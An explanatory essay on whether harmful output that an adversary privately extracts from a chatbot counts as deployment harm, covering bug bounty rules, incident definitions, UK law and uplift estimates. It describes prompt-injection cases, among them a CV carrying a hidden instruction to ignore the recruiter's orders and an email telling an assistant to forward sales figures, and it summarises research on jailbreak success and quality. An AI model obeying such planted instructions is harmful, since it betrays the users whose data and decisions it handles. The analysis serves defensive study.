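# When attacker-elicited harmful output should count as a genuine deployment harm

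## What an attacker-elicited output is, and who can be harmed by it

Organisations that offer chatbots to the public set rules about what the chatbots may write. A shop, for example, wants its chatbot to answer questions about deliveries and refunds, not to produce slurs, threats or instructions for crimes. The companies that build the underlying language models train them to refuse requests for such content, and the shop usually adds its own instructions and filters. Some users still try to get past these safeguards, out of curiosity or malice or because it is their job, and with enough patience many succeed. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether the deployer (the organisation that offers the system to users, whether or not it built the model) should count the resulting outputs as harm done by its product.

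Suppose a user spends an evening trying to get a shop's chatbot to write a slur, and succeeds after twenty failed attempts. The user reads the slur, laughs and closes the window without keeping a copy. Nobody else sees it, and the next morning the chatbot is answering questions about parcels as usual. What harm occurred?

At first glance, the output did no harm. The user wanted the word, already knew it, and did most of the work of getting the chatbot to write it. But the shop had decided that its chatbot should not write such things. If the shop keeps a harm accounting, a record of the injuries, risks and costs it attributes to its system, it has to decide whether to include the incident and where.

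### The two conditions

This case is hard because only a determined adversary can extract the output, and only that adversary sees it. An adversary here is a user who deliberately works to make a system produce what its rules forbid. If ordinary users could also get the output, or if anyone else saw it, the case would look quite different, as these invented examples show.

| | Seen only by the person who got the output | Seen by others |
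|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary user** | A customer asks about a late parcel and the chatbot answers with a slur. | A customer asks for a gift message, the chatbot slips in a slur, and the shop prints it on the card. |
| **Adversary** | A user works all evening to extract a slur, reads it and closes the window. | A user works all evening to extract a slur, then sends it to a colleague it insults. |

The customer with the late parcel did nothing to invite the slur and has a legitimate complaint against the shop, as does the person who opens the gift. The insulted colleague has also been wronged, though mostly by the sender, and how much of the blame the shop shares is debatable. In the remaining case, the user sees the output alone and closes the window. This is both an elicited output, which appears only because an adversary worked to extract it, and an own-session output, which is shown only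 to the user whose session produced it.

Microsoft has a team that attacks the company's own AI products to find their weaknesses. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, team members Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) also distinguish adversaries from ordinary users, and judge that the same content is probably worse when an innocent user encounters it than when an adversary elicits it. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the adversary's case is a lesser harm or no harm at all.

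Both conditions are less clear-cut than they appear in the table. Determination, for instance, comes in degrees. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple, hand-written tricks often work as well as methods that require mathematical access to the model, and sometimes better. If a trick takes ten seconds, an ordinary user might stumble on something similar, which puts the output closer to the table's top row.

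It is also sometimes unclear whether an output is private. A taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists logging and monitoring users' activity among the defences a deployer can use. A copy of the slur may therefore be stored on the shop's server, where an employee may read it. It still seems reasonable to call the output private, since reading such things is the employee's job, but a deployer with many human reviewers should not assume that the reviewers are unaffected.

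The hard case covers only output, meaning words or images on one person's screen, but many chatbots can also take actions. NIST notes that when a model can use tools, its own user may manipulate those tools and even run commands on the database behind them. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, passes on the example of a customer who tries to trick a car seller's chatbot into quoting a large discount. If the seller has to honour the quote, it loses money, however private the conversation was.

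### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the victim

The user at the shop's chatbot was attempting a jailbreak, which is an input or conversation by which a user gets a model to produce output it is meant to refuse. People often confuse this with prompt injection, in which text from a third party hijacks a system working for someone else. The confusion matters when counting harms because the two attacks have different victims.

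*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a simple example of prompt injection. A recruiter's system asks a language model to score each CV against a job's requirements. One candidate has hidden a line of text in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model may well follow the hidden instruction, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing inside it firmly separates the recruiter's instruction from the candidate's data. If it does, the recruiter gets a bad shortlist and a better candidate may lose an interview, though neither had any part in the attack. They may never find out it happened.

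Simon Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", distinguished it from jailbreaking in a March 2024 entry in the blog series *Prompt injection*, after tiring of seeing people use the term for both. Willison says the most common risk from a jailbreak is a "screenshot attack", in which someone tricks a model into writing something embarrassing and publishes a picture of it. The theoretical worst case is that the model helps its user commit a crime the user could not otherwise have committed. Willison considers prompt injection more serious because it targets applications that hold other people's data. In Willison's example, an assistant reads and sends its owner's email. A stranger emails the owner a message telling the assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to the stranger. If the assistant complies, the owner loses confidential data without having entered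 any prompt.

Willison's formal definitions, however, depend on how an attack works, not on who carries it out. That 2024 entry defines prompt injection as any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a developer's trusted instructions, and jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into the model. An attack on the shop's chatbot can meet both definitions. If the rule against slurs is a line in the shop's instructions, a user who gets the chatbot to break it has exploited that joining. Willison acknowledges the overlap and notes that a prompt injection can sometimes be used to jailbreak a model.

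NIST classifies the attacks by who carries them out, which is more useful here. In a direct prompting attack, such as a jailbreak, the attacker is the system's primary user. An indirect prompt injection comes from a third party and often harms the primary user. Under this classification, the shop's user is a jailbreaker whatever the mechanism, but the candidate with the doctored CV is not.

Prompt injection usually has a victim, but a jailbreak often does not. *Beware EviLLM* (2026), which studies a different attack in which an outsider plants security holes in the code a model writes for its users, notes of jailbreaks that "in many cases it is unclear who the victim of the attack is". A deployer that files prompt injections and jailbreaks under one heading may dismiss the theft of a user's emails as merely embarrassing output, or record a jailbreak that harmed no one as if someone had lost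 their data.

### Four things people call harm

People use the word "harm" for at least four different things. The first is an injury, where somebody ends up worse off in body, money, privacy, dignity or legal rights. The second is a risk of injury, where nobody is worse off yet but somebody is now more likely to be. The third is a sign that the system does what its makers meant it not to do. The fourth is what companies call harm when they mean damage to their own business, such as bad press, lost customers or staff time spent on the problem.

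These can occur separately. Suppose the adversary asks for a convincing letter from a bank instead of a slur. The letter creates only a risk of injury until a pensioner receives it and sends money. Suppose instead that a swindler asks the chatbot for an ordinary birthday greeting and uses it to win a lonely person's trust. The victim's loss may be just as great, but there was no reason for the chatbot to refuse, so the greeting isn't evidence of a fault. A forged screenshot of a slur that the chatbot never wrote can harm the shop as much as a real one. The evening with the real slur yields some evidence of a fault and a trivial computing expense. It injures no one unless the user counts as injured, and any risk to other people is hard to identify.

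Published schemes for describing AI failures do not always distinguish harmful output from harm to a person. Bullwinkel and colleagues sensibly separate a system's weakness from the impact of exploiting it, but they use "impact" for both. In one of their case studies, a model that reads images complies with malicious instructions written across a picture, and the impact is the generation of illegal content. In another, they connect a jailbroken model to speech software to build an automated scammer, and the impact is that a person falls for the scam and may lose money or have their identity stolen.

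Something similar happens in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common form for outsiders to report faults in AI systems. It defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, and says expressly that a flaw need not involve malice or have caused harm yet. The shop's chatbot fits that definition. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and an incident is a real-world event that has resulted in "harm, loss, or policy violations". By that test the evening with the slur is an incident, because the chatbot broke a policy. This breadth causes few problems in a reporting form, which is meant to let people report first and sort the reports later. It is a problem for harm accounting, because it counts a policy violation as an incident without establishing that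 anyone was harmed. A narrower usage defines an incident as an event in which harm occurred and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to harm, which at least leaves open whether the slur was a harm.

Jailbreak research usually measures the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that produce forbidden output, but studies disagree about what qualifies. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) examines how studies use different evaluators, prompts, classifiers and moderation schemes to measure harmfulness, and warns that the inconsistency makes safety claims harder to compare and rely on. Even a consistent measure would count only outputs. Willison describes a test from October 2025 in which Milad Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, and a contest with 500 human participants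 defeated every one. That is strong evidence that the defences can be beaten, but it doesn't show how often anyone is hurt, since contestants could win without harming anyone.

### The dispute

Some people argue that an output harms nobody if only the attacker sees it. Google (2023) excluded such content from its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting faults. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that jailbreaks typically affect the user's own session, so their impact on users is hard to assess. This is a weaker claim than saying they have no impact. People who hold this view can add that someone who breaks the rules to get a slur has little reason to complain about receiving one. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* forbids attempts to circumvent safety protections and allows the company to restrict the accounts of repeat offenders.

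The other side regards the output as a product failure, whoever caused it, because the system did not follow a rule the deployer set. On this view, an adversary's bad intentions explain how the failure came to light but don't make it less of a failure.

Much of this disagreement comes from two groups answering different questions. "Nobody was hurt" is a claim about injury, "the product failed" is a claim about fault, and both may well be true of the evening with the slur. The groups still disagree about where to record such an event. Those who see a product failure want it in the same record as injuries, or close to it, while their opponents think that would fill the record with events that hurt no one. The claim that nobody was hurt also assumes that what happens in the session stays there. The adversary's rule-breaking doesn't support that assumption, because it affects who deserves the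 blame but not whether a third person gets hurt.

In June 2026, a dispute of this kind took two commercial models offline. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic complied by disabling both for every customer (Willison, 2026). Anthropic understood that the order was prompted by a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. It had reviewed a demonstration that found a small number of minor, previously known software vulnerabilities, and it replied that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's report, thought the model was working as intended. Anthropic's account mentions no victim, and the parties disagreed about the risk, so the only undisputed harm was to the company.

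A private output could matter in several ways, and which ones apply depends heavily on its content. Fewer apply to a slur than to a workable poison recipe or a sexual image of a neighbour. The adversary may use the output against other people, in which case the quantity to estimate is uplift, meaning how much access to the system increases a person's chance of causing injury. The output may injure the person who extracted it, someone it describes, or the owner of a work it copies. It may become public and damage the deployer's reputation. Users who are not attacking the system may run into the same failure. The output may also reveal something about the system that the deployer needs to know, even if the output itself never hurts anyone. A deployer that dismisses such outputs may also weaken the norms that keep its staff, users and competitors careful.

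## How companies and public bodies record these outputs

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI publish rules on which faults they want outsiders to report, and several public bodies have defined what they mean by an AI incident. Most of these rules have purposes other than recording harm, so a deployer can't simply copy one. But each includes a test for which outputs count, and the shop's slur passes only some of these tests.

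### What the companies accept and pay for

A bug bounty is meant only to bring in reports of faults that the company can fix. Google's 2023 rules for AI products list each kind of attack as in or out of scope. Using a product to generate forbidden, misleading or false content "in your own session" is out of scope. An attack is usually in scope because it has a victim other than the attacker. For example, a prompt injection counts if the victim cannot see it and it changes the victim's account or assets. Extracting training data counts if the data are sensitive and not public.

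The own-session exclusion applies whether or not the user wanted the content, and it covers hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) as well as jailbreaks. The case of the customer who asked about a late parcel and got a slur would be out of scope, and so would that of someone who got a dangerously wrong answer about a medicine. Both people can be harmed, and Google has a separate channel for reporting such content, so the exclusion does not mean that the content is harmless.

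Another exclusion in the same rules is closer to a judgement about harm. Google doesn't pay people for showing that a product can do something harmful that other tools can already do, such as answer a harmful question whose answer is already online. This rule excludes the slur too, since the adversary already knew the word. It doesn't exclude a poison recipe that no search engine would find, but the recipe is still out of scope if it appears only in the adversary's own session.

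In December 2024 Google gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks from its programme that rewards the first person to report a fault. The impact of a jailbreak within a user's own session is difficult to judge. Staff struggle to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which they need to know to reward the first report. Any model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be impossible. The second and third reasons are good grounds for not offering a reward, but they have no bearing on harm, because they would be just as true if every jailbreak injured someone.

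In the same post, Google concedes that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects on Gen AI systems", but it does not say whether they leave any person worse off. Google also planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to find objective ways of classifying their impact. This suggests that it had not already concluded that the impact was zero.

Google launched a dedicated AI bug bounty in October 2025 that excludes jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company as saying that a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google still asks people to report such issues through the products themselves, with details of the model and the context. The top reward, $20,000, is for attacks that modify a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search. Prompt injections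 are also out of scope, but the programme pays for attacks that leak sensitive information without the user's approval, so an injection that forwarded somebody's email would presumably qualify because of its result.

Microsoft's guidance on jailbreaks says that a jailbreak is a technique and should have no severity of its own, because severity depends on the consequences of the whole event. Microsoft describes harmful content shown to a single user as an isolated incident that, "while harmful, is limited". The incident becomes more severe if the system takes automated actions or if other people could see the content. Under this approach, a slur shown only to the user who elicited it is recorded as a small harm, though the guidance doesn't explain who is harmed.

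Counting viewers is a crude way to measure harm. Instructions for a firebomb, the guidance's own example of jailbroken content, could do more damage with one reader than a slur could with a hundred. Microsoft partly accounts for this by also basing severity on which safeguard the jailbreak bypassed.

Microsoft sorts reports of AI faults with a published severity scale, often called a bug bar. It rates a prompt injection as Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data without that user doing anything, and as Important if the user has to click on something. For now, Microsoft gives content issues no severity rating, classifying them only as in or out of scope, and it describes the whole area as emerging.

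The scale's content categories include inappropriate language, which explicitly includes slurs. A slur can fall into that category even if only the user who asked for it sees it. But Microsoft also considers the depth of the model's response, the availability of the information and the nature of the user's interaction, so staff could still reject a slur that a user spent hours trying to elicit. If they accepted it, they could not use the scale to rank it below nerve-gas instructions. That may be tolerable for deciding which reports to investigate, but an accounting of harms that doesn't record how large each one is would be of little use.

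The list also shows that scope has little to do with harm. It includes child sexual abuse material, yet Microsoft's security centre cannot accept reports of it and directs people to other channels. This does not imply that Microsoft considers the material harmless.

OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026 for risks of abuse that don't qualify as ordinary security flaws. Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI excludes general breaches of its content policy "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact", and its examples are jailbreaks that produce rude language, much like the shop's slur, or information that anyone could easily find with a search engine.

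OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that could lead directly to user harm and that it can fix in discrete steps. The second condition doesn't depend on how severe the harm is, so a dangerous flaw with no clear remedy could fail it. Similarly, a third party's prompt injection must work at least half the time to qualify, so an attack that robs one in three of its targets would not qualify, despite the harm to the people robbed.

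OpenAI also runs occasional private bounties for particular kinds of harm, including biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. In these, it invites researchers to submit forbidden content that a determined person can extract in a private session, which the public programme excludes. The researchers don't plan to make anybody ill, so the output injures no one. OpenAI still wants to see it because other people could use the same content to cause harm.

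The absence of a CVE identifier is equally poor evidence of harmlessness. CVE identifiers are numbers in a public catalogue that lets security staff refer to the same software flaw. Under its November 2025 policy, OpenAI (2025) doesn't assign them to jailbreaks and asks people to report those through other channels. But it generally doesn't assign them to flaws on its own servers either, even though such flaws could expose users' data.

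### The precedent of self-inflicted scripting

Security teams faced a similar problem before chatbots were common. Cross-site scripting (XSS) is a flaw in a website that lets an attacker run malicious code in a victim's browser as though the code came from the site. The attacker may then be able to take over the victim's account. Self-inflicted XSS, or self-XSS, works only if victims enter the code themselves. A stranger might persuade them that pasting a line of text will unlock a hidden feature.

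Many bug bounty programmes refuse to pay for scripting flaws that work only if victims enter the code themselves. HackerOne, which runs bounties for other organisations, closes such reports as invalid unless the flaw also allows an attack on a different account, according to its *Core Ineligible Findings*. Google's general bounty rules warn that a report may not qualify if, for example, the victim must type code into Google Maps by hand and then double-click an error message. Microsoft is less dismissive and rates such flaws as Low on its scale for online services.

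This resembles a private jailbreak in that both depend on a user doing something strange and both seem to affect only that user's session. If security teams can disregard private jailbreaks, perhaps they can disregard this too.

But unlike the user at the shop's chatbot, the person who pastes the code has been tricked. As Wikipedia's *Self-XSS* explains, the code lets an attacker hijack that person's account. Firefox, Chrome and Facebook have responded with warnings, which makes sense when the user doesn't understand what is happening. The chatbot user does understand and would ignore a warning. The private jailbreak is less harmful than self-XSS in this respect because it may have no victim.

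In one respect, a jailbreak can be much worse than users running code in their own accounts. Those users normally gain nothing, since they can already read their own messages and change their own settings. A jailbreak can give users something they did not have before, and they can still use it after they close the window. HackerOne makes an exception when a flaw threatens a different account, but a person poisoned with the help of a chatbot's output may not have an account at all. For chatbots, the equivalent exception would cover any output that could hurt someone outside the session.

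The slur is therefore quite like self-XSS, since the user already had the word, but the poison recipe is not. This may be why Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all consider whether information is available elsewhere. The user gains little from information that is, so the analogy mostly holds. It is much less reassuring that an output stayed in one session if the information wasn't available elsewhere.

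Self-XSS also shows how a minor flaw can become serious. Its impact is usually very low, but an attacker who combines it with a flaw that sends forged requests from the victim's browser can do as much damage as with ordinary cross-site scripting. Similarly, a shop's chatbot that can only talk today may be able to issue refunds next year, and a jailbreak that once produced rude words could then cost the shop money. A deployer can raise the rating of a report it originally rated low, but it may have forgotten one it closed as invalid.

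### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Bounty rules deal with faults, whereas most public definitions begin with harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, spent more than 18 months developing definitions with outside experts and policymakers. OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these harms:

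- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of them.

Because the definition covers "use" as well as malfunction, a deployer can't exclude an event simply because the user had bad intentions. But a broken rule is not enough to make an event an incident. The slur that one person requested and read doesn't fit anything on the list, and it is hard to see how it could plausibly lead to something that does. The OECD mentions damage to reputation as a harm that is hard to quantify but does not list it separately, so embarrassment at the shop wouldn't obviously make the event an incident either.

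The weak point in the OECD's definition is the word "communities". The OECD also runs a monitor that collects reports of AI incidents and hazards from public sources and explains how it labels them. OECD's *Studies Warn of AI Chatbot Jailbreaking Vulnerability* (2025) covers research showing that many chatbots are easy to jailbreak. Its summary describes a risk that would arise if someone exploited the weakness, yet its explanation calls the generation of harmful content "a clear harm to communities". OECD's *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (2025) uses similar reasoning about a case in which security researchers got a model to give firebomb instructions. Both explanations treat harmful content as harm without identifying a community that suffered any. An AI system wrote the summaries, and the OECD warns that the monitor does not represent its official views. A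 deployer would do better to follow the definition than these applications of it.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that no consensus definition of an incident had emerged by July 2025. Its own definition includes near misses, which are events that could have caused real-world harm but did not. An unused poison recipe could therefore be a hazard under the OECD's definition and an incident under this one, so it is risky to compare totals from different sources.

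The AI Incident Database, a public archive, defines an incident in its editorial guide as an alleged harm or near-harm event to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. An issue is an alleged harm or near harm that has yet to occur or be detected. The database's *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, explains part of the choice of words. "Accidents" and "malfunctions" would have left out intentional harms, and "vulnerabilities" and "hazards" do not describe events.

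So a malicious user can cause an incident, but a weakness alone doesn't count as one. For example, the AI Incident Database doesn't count a news story about small changes to street signs that fool image-recognition software, because nobody has yet exploited the vulnerability. The evening at the shop is harder to classify. The user exploited a weakness, but the result was a word on a screen, and nobody came close to being hurt. The event doesn't seem to qualify as an incident, and it is an issue only if someone can say what harm is still to come.

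A more basic limitation for this purpose is that the archive records only publicly documented allegations. The same chatbot output may get an entry if the user posts a screenshot, but leaves nothing to document if the user just closes the window. The AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT incidents and issues* describes early cases of people tricking ChatGPT into giving instructions for murder and bomb-making. It was not known whether anyone had carried them out, but the article says the episodes affected OpenAI's reputation. A deployer needs its own logs to find out how often private outputs occur, because public archives can't show this.

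Some laws set a much higher threshold. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only the part about fundamental rights doesn't explicitly require seriousness, so a private output could most easily qualify there. A sexual image of a real person might qualify, but the slur would not.

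California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of the most advanced models and would not cover the shop. Its "critical safety incidents" include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. They also include death or injury after someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or its developer loses control of it. The remaining kind, which requires no injury, occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A jailbreak is different because the user deceives the model.

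The differences are easiest to see if the content and its consequences change while the extraction stays the same.

| Definition | A slur, read once | A workable poison recipe, never used | The same recipe, used to kill one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Neither incident nor hazard | Hazard | Incident |
| Definition that includes near misses | Not an incident | Probably a near miss, so an incident | Incident |
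| AI Incident Database | Probably neither incident nor issue | Issue, if someone makes it public | Incident, if someone makes it public |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | No | No | Yes, if the output led to the death |
| California SB 53, "critical safety incident" | No | No | No, because the scale is too small |

None of these definitions counts the slur. They disagree most about the unused recipe, where the session was just as private but the content was dangerous. The last column also shows why a deployer can't use the legal thresholds as its own. One death would fall below California's threshold, but that would be a poor reason for a deployer to leave it out of its record. Whether the deployer would owe compensation is a separate question of product liability law.

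### One-to-one chatbots under the UK's Online Safety Act

The UK Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) requires certain internet services to assess and reduce risks to their users. Parliament wrote it mainly with search engines and social media in mind. The Act defines a "user-to-user service" as one where other users may encounter content that a user generates, uploads or shares. A conversation that only one person sees doesn't fit this definition.

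The regulator, Ofcom, says in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) that the Act does not apply to a chatbot that lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and cannot generate pornographic content. The Act would probably not apply to the shop's chatbot, which answers questions about parcels from the shop's own records. It would apply to a general assistant that searches the web, although that assistant's conversations are just as private.

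Ofcom's summary doesn't settle how the condition about pornography applies to an image generator that refuses every request for pornography until a determined user gets past its safeguards. One could say that the system can generate pornography, since it has done so, or that the deployer doesn't offer it. On the first reading, a single private jailbreak would be evidence that the Act applies to the whole service.

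The UK government has been trying to close this gap throughout 2026. On 15 February it announced that it would amend the Crime and Policing Bill so that it could bring more chatbots under the rules on illegal content (UK government, 2026). Hanson and Levitt (2026) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* that services which draw answers only from their underlying model and have no sharing features remained unregulated under the Act. The bill became law on 29 April, according to *Online Safety* by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The new law lets ministers change the rules but did not itself extend them to those chatbots.

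On 8 December, ministers began a consultation on how to use the power. *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (Reuters, 2026) reports that they are asking how to close the gap, not whether to, and that they propose a new category of AI services under Ofcom's supervision. *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (UK government, 2026) says that the consultation closes on 26 January 2027 and that the government intends to put regulations before Parliament later that year. For now, a standalone chatbot that meets Ofcom's three conditions stays outside the Act.

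Once the new rules apply, providers will have to assess how likely their chatbots are to generate illegal material and reduce that likelihood. Those that fail will face Ofcom fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The test would then be whether the content is illegal, regardless of whether anyone besides the user sees it. A slur that an adult asks for and reads alone is unlikely to meet that test, but child sexual abuse material would. The announcement does not distinguish between content that users come across by accident and content they work to extract. However, its main concern is clearly children and vulnerable people, most of whom are not trying to elicit harmful output.

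The government and Google also draw nearly opposite conclusions from the privacy of chatbot conversations. In its announcement, the government points out that chatbots talk to one person in private, often for hours, which makes harm harder for parents to notice and for regulators to find. Google cited a similar difficulty as a reason to exclude jailbreaks from its bounty. Both positions are reasonable, because Google was deciding what to pay outsiders for, while ministers are deciding what to supervise. The shop's position is closer to the ministers', because it is responsible for the service and may be the only one besides the user able to see what happened.

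## When the attacker uses the output against other people

An attacker can injure other people with an output that nobody else has seen. Somebody can read a poison recipe in private and use it on a neighbour a week later. Malicious code does nothing in the chat window where a model writes it, but it may do a great deal of damage if someone runs it on a hospital's computers. When a session is private, the deployer knows that only the attacker has seen the output, but doesn't know what the attacker will do with it.

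The system's uplift is how much it adds to the attacker's chance of injuring someone. This depends on what the attacker could have done without the system. For example, a skilled poisoner who already has the recipe gets no uplift from reading it again.

### Estimating the added injury

A deployer can estimate the injury that an output adds with a short formula:

N × s × (q1 − q0) × L

N is the number of people who would try to use the system to hurt others in a given period, such as a year, and s is the chance that any one of them extracts the output. An attacker's chance of carrying out the attack is q1 with the output and q0 without it, so the uplift is q1 − q0. L is the loss from each successful attack. N × s is the expected number of attackers who obtain the output, N × s × (q1 − q0) is the expected number of extra successful attacks, and multiplying that by L gives the expected extra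 loss.

These invented numbers for a single year show how much the result depends on the content.

| | Slur | Easily found recipe | Rare technical capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, would-be attackers | 10,000 | 200 | 5 |
| s, chance of extraction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| q0, chance of success without the output | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| q1, chance of success with the output | 0.9 | 0.051 | 0.011 |
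| L, serious injuries per successful attack | 0.001 | 2 | 10,000 |
| **Expected added injuries** | **0** | **0.2** | **10** |

The slur provides no uplift, because anyone who wants to insult a colleague already knows the word, so it makes no difference how many people try to elicit it or how easily they succeed. The easily found recipe saves an attacker some searching, which makes an attack very slightly more likely to succeed. Only five people would try to extract the rare capability, each with a 2% chance of succeeding, yet it adds 50 times as much expected injury as the recipe.

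Those ten injuries a year are a long-run average, based on one extra attack every thousand years that injures 10,000 people. A deployer that recorded only injuries that had already happened would almost certainly record zero every year and learn nothing about the risk.

The formula treats the number of attacks and the loss from each as fixed, but an attacker who saves time may attack more people, and people who would not otherwise have tried may do so if attacks become easier. An output can also increase the loss from a successful attack. A thief who would have got in anyway but steals ten times as much with the output has no uplift in the narrow sense. To include such cases, a deployer can replace (q1 − q0) × L with q1 × L1 − q0 × L0, where L1 and L0 are the losses with and without the output. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on criminals and state-backed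 groups that used the company's Claude models, uses "uplift" in this wider sense, to mean how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without, judged by speed, scale and depth.

The result can also be negative. If the recipe is wrong and the poisoner trusts it, q1 may be lower than q0.

N is hard to estimate, even for a company with good records. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. That count is only a rough guide to the number of attackers, because it omits everyone the company missed and one person can hold many accounts. For example, someone in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to mass-produce fake news with Claude.

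But q0 is probably the hardest number to choose, because it depends on what else the attacker could use. Suppose three companies' chatbots can all supply the rare capability. An attacker has a 0.001 chance of success with no chatbot and a 0.011 chance with any one of them. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its chatbot would change nothing, because the attacker would use one of the others. Yet the three together have made the attack eleven times as likely to succeed. Anthropic made a similar comparison in June 2026 when it replied to the US government that other public models could find the same software vulnerabilities. The comparison fairly measures what one company adds, but if every company uses it, none of them will record the injury. It would be better to estimate q0 twice, once assuming that the attacker has no AI and once assuming access to rival systems.

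For the shop, the uplift under the second estimate will usually be very small. Someone planning a poisoning has no reason to use a parcel-tracking chatbot when the same underlying model is available elsewhere, unless the shop's version is easier to jailbreak.

### Whether a jailbroken answer is any use

An attack that gets past a refusal can still produce a bad answer, which does little to raise q1. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce an attack whose inventors reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4, but got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. Many earlier studies had counted an attack as successful if the model didn't refuse.

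Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT in response, a test with 313 forbidden questions. A refusal scores zero, and any other answer gets the average of two marks, for how specific and how convincing it is. To find out whether jailbreaks make answers worse, they applied 37 jailbreaks to a model with no safety training, which would have answered without them. They also applied the jailbreaks to harmless exam questions put to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to produce worse answers.

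This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker can try more than one jailbreak. Someone who tried them all and kept the best answer to each question would have scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on each of three safety-trained models. But Souly and colleagues chose questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so even a perfect score implies very little uplift.

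*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss of quality more precisely. Bomb instructions are hard to grade because few people have the expertise and nobody should test them. So the researchers took harmless biology and mathematics questions with known answers and made models refuse them. They instructed the model to refuse a subject, trained it to refuse, or reworded school arithmetic to be about bombs or drugs, which set off the model's existing safeguards. To check that the rewording had not simply confused the model, they also reworded the arithmetic to be about unicorns and other odd but harmless subjects.

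They then tried eight kinds of attack across five benchmarks and compared the jailbroken model's accuracy with its normal accuracy. The jailbreak tax is the share of normal accuracy that disappears:

(normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ normal accuracy

The tax counts only questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals don't inflate it. The worst loss of accuracy was 92%, which would take a model that normally gets 94 of 100 sums right down to about 8. In one problem about drug couriers' pay, a jailbroken model showed detailed working but answered 7 kilograms instead of 20. An attacker who didn't already know the answer might well have believed it.

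But the losses varied greatly. Some attacks caused almost none, and an attack's success at getting answers had no clear relation to how good those answers were, so a deployer can't use the attack success rate to estimate q1. Nikolić and colleagues also found that larger versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 model lost about as much as smaller ones, which suggested that the losses might persist as models improved.

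More recent evidence suggests the opposite. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with biology questions. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal performance. Opus 4.6, when allowed to reason at length, lost an average of 7.7%, and only about 2% under the strongest attack. The result may differ from the one for Llama because most of these jailbreaks disguised the request in some kind of code, which stronger models are better at reading. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of putting each question and kept the best result, as a patient attacker would.

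The study covered only one company's models, and most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current filters. But Anthropic has since released stronger models, and the trend suggests that these would lose even less performance when jailbroken. A deployer would be unwise to assume that a jailbroken answer is poor.

Longer tasks may be an exception. In a preliminary test in which a version of Opus 4.6 carried out a task instead of answering questions, Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 40%. Small losses could add up over many steps. A model that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time completes all ten about 60% of the time. If a jailbreak takes away 8% of its accuracy at each step, it completes them only about 26% of the time. This assumes that nobody notices a mistake along the way. An attacker can fix code that fails to run, but may not notice a mistake in a poison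 until it is too late to correct it.

### What attackers have achieved

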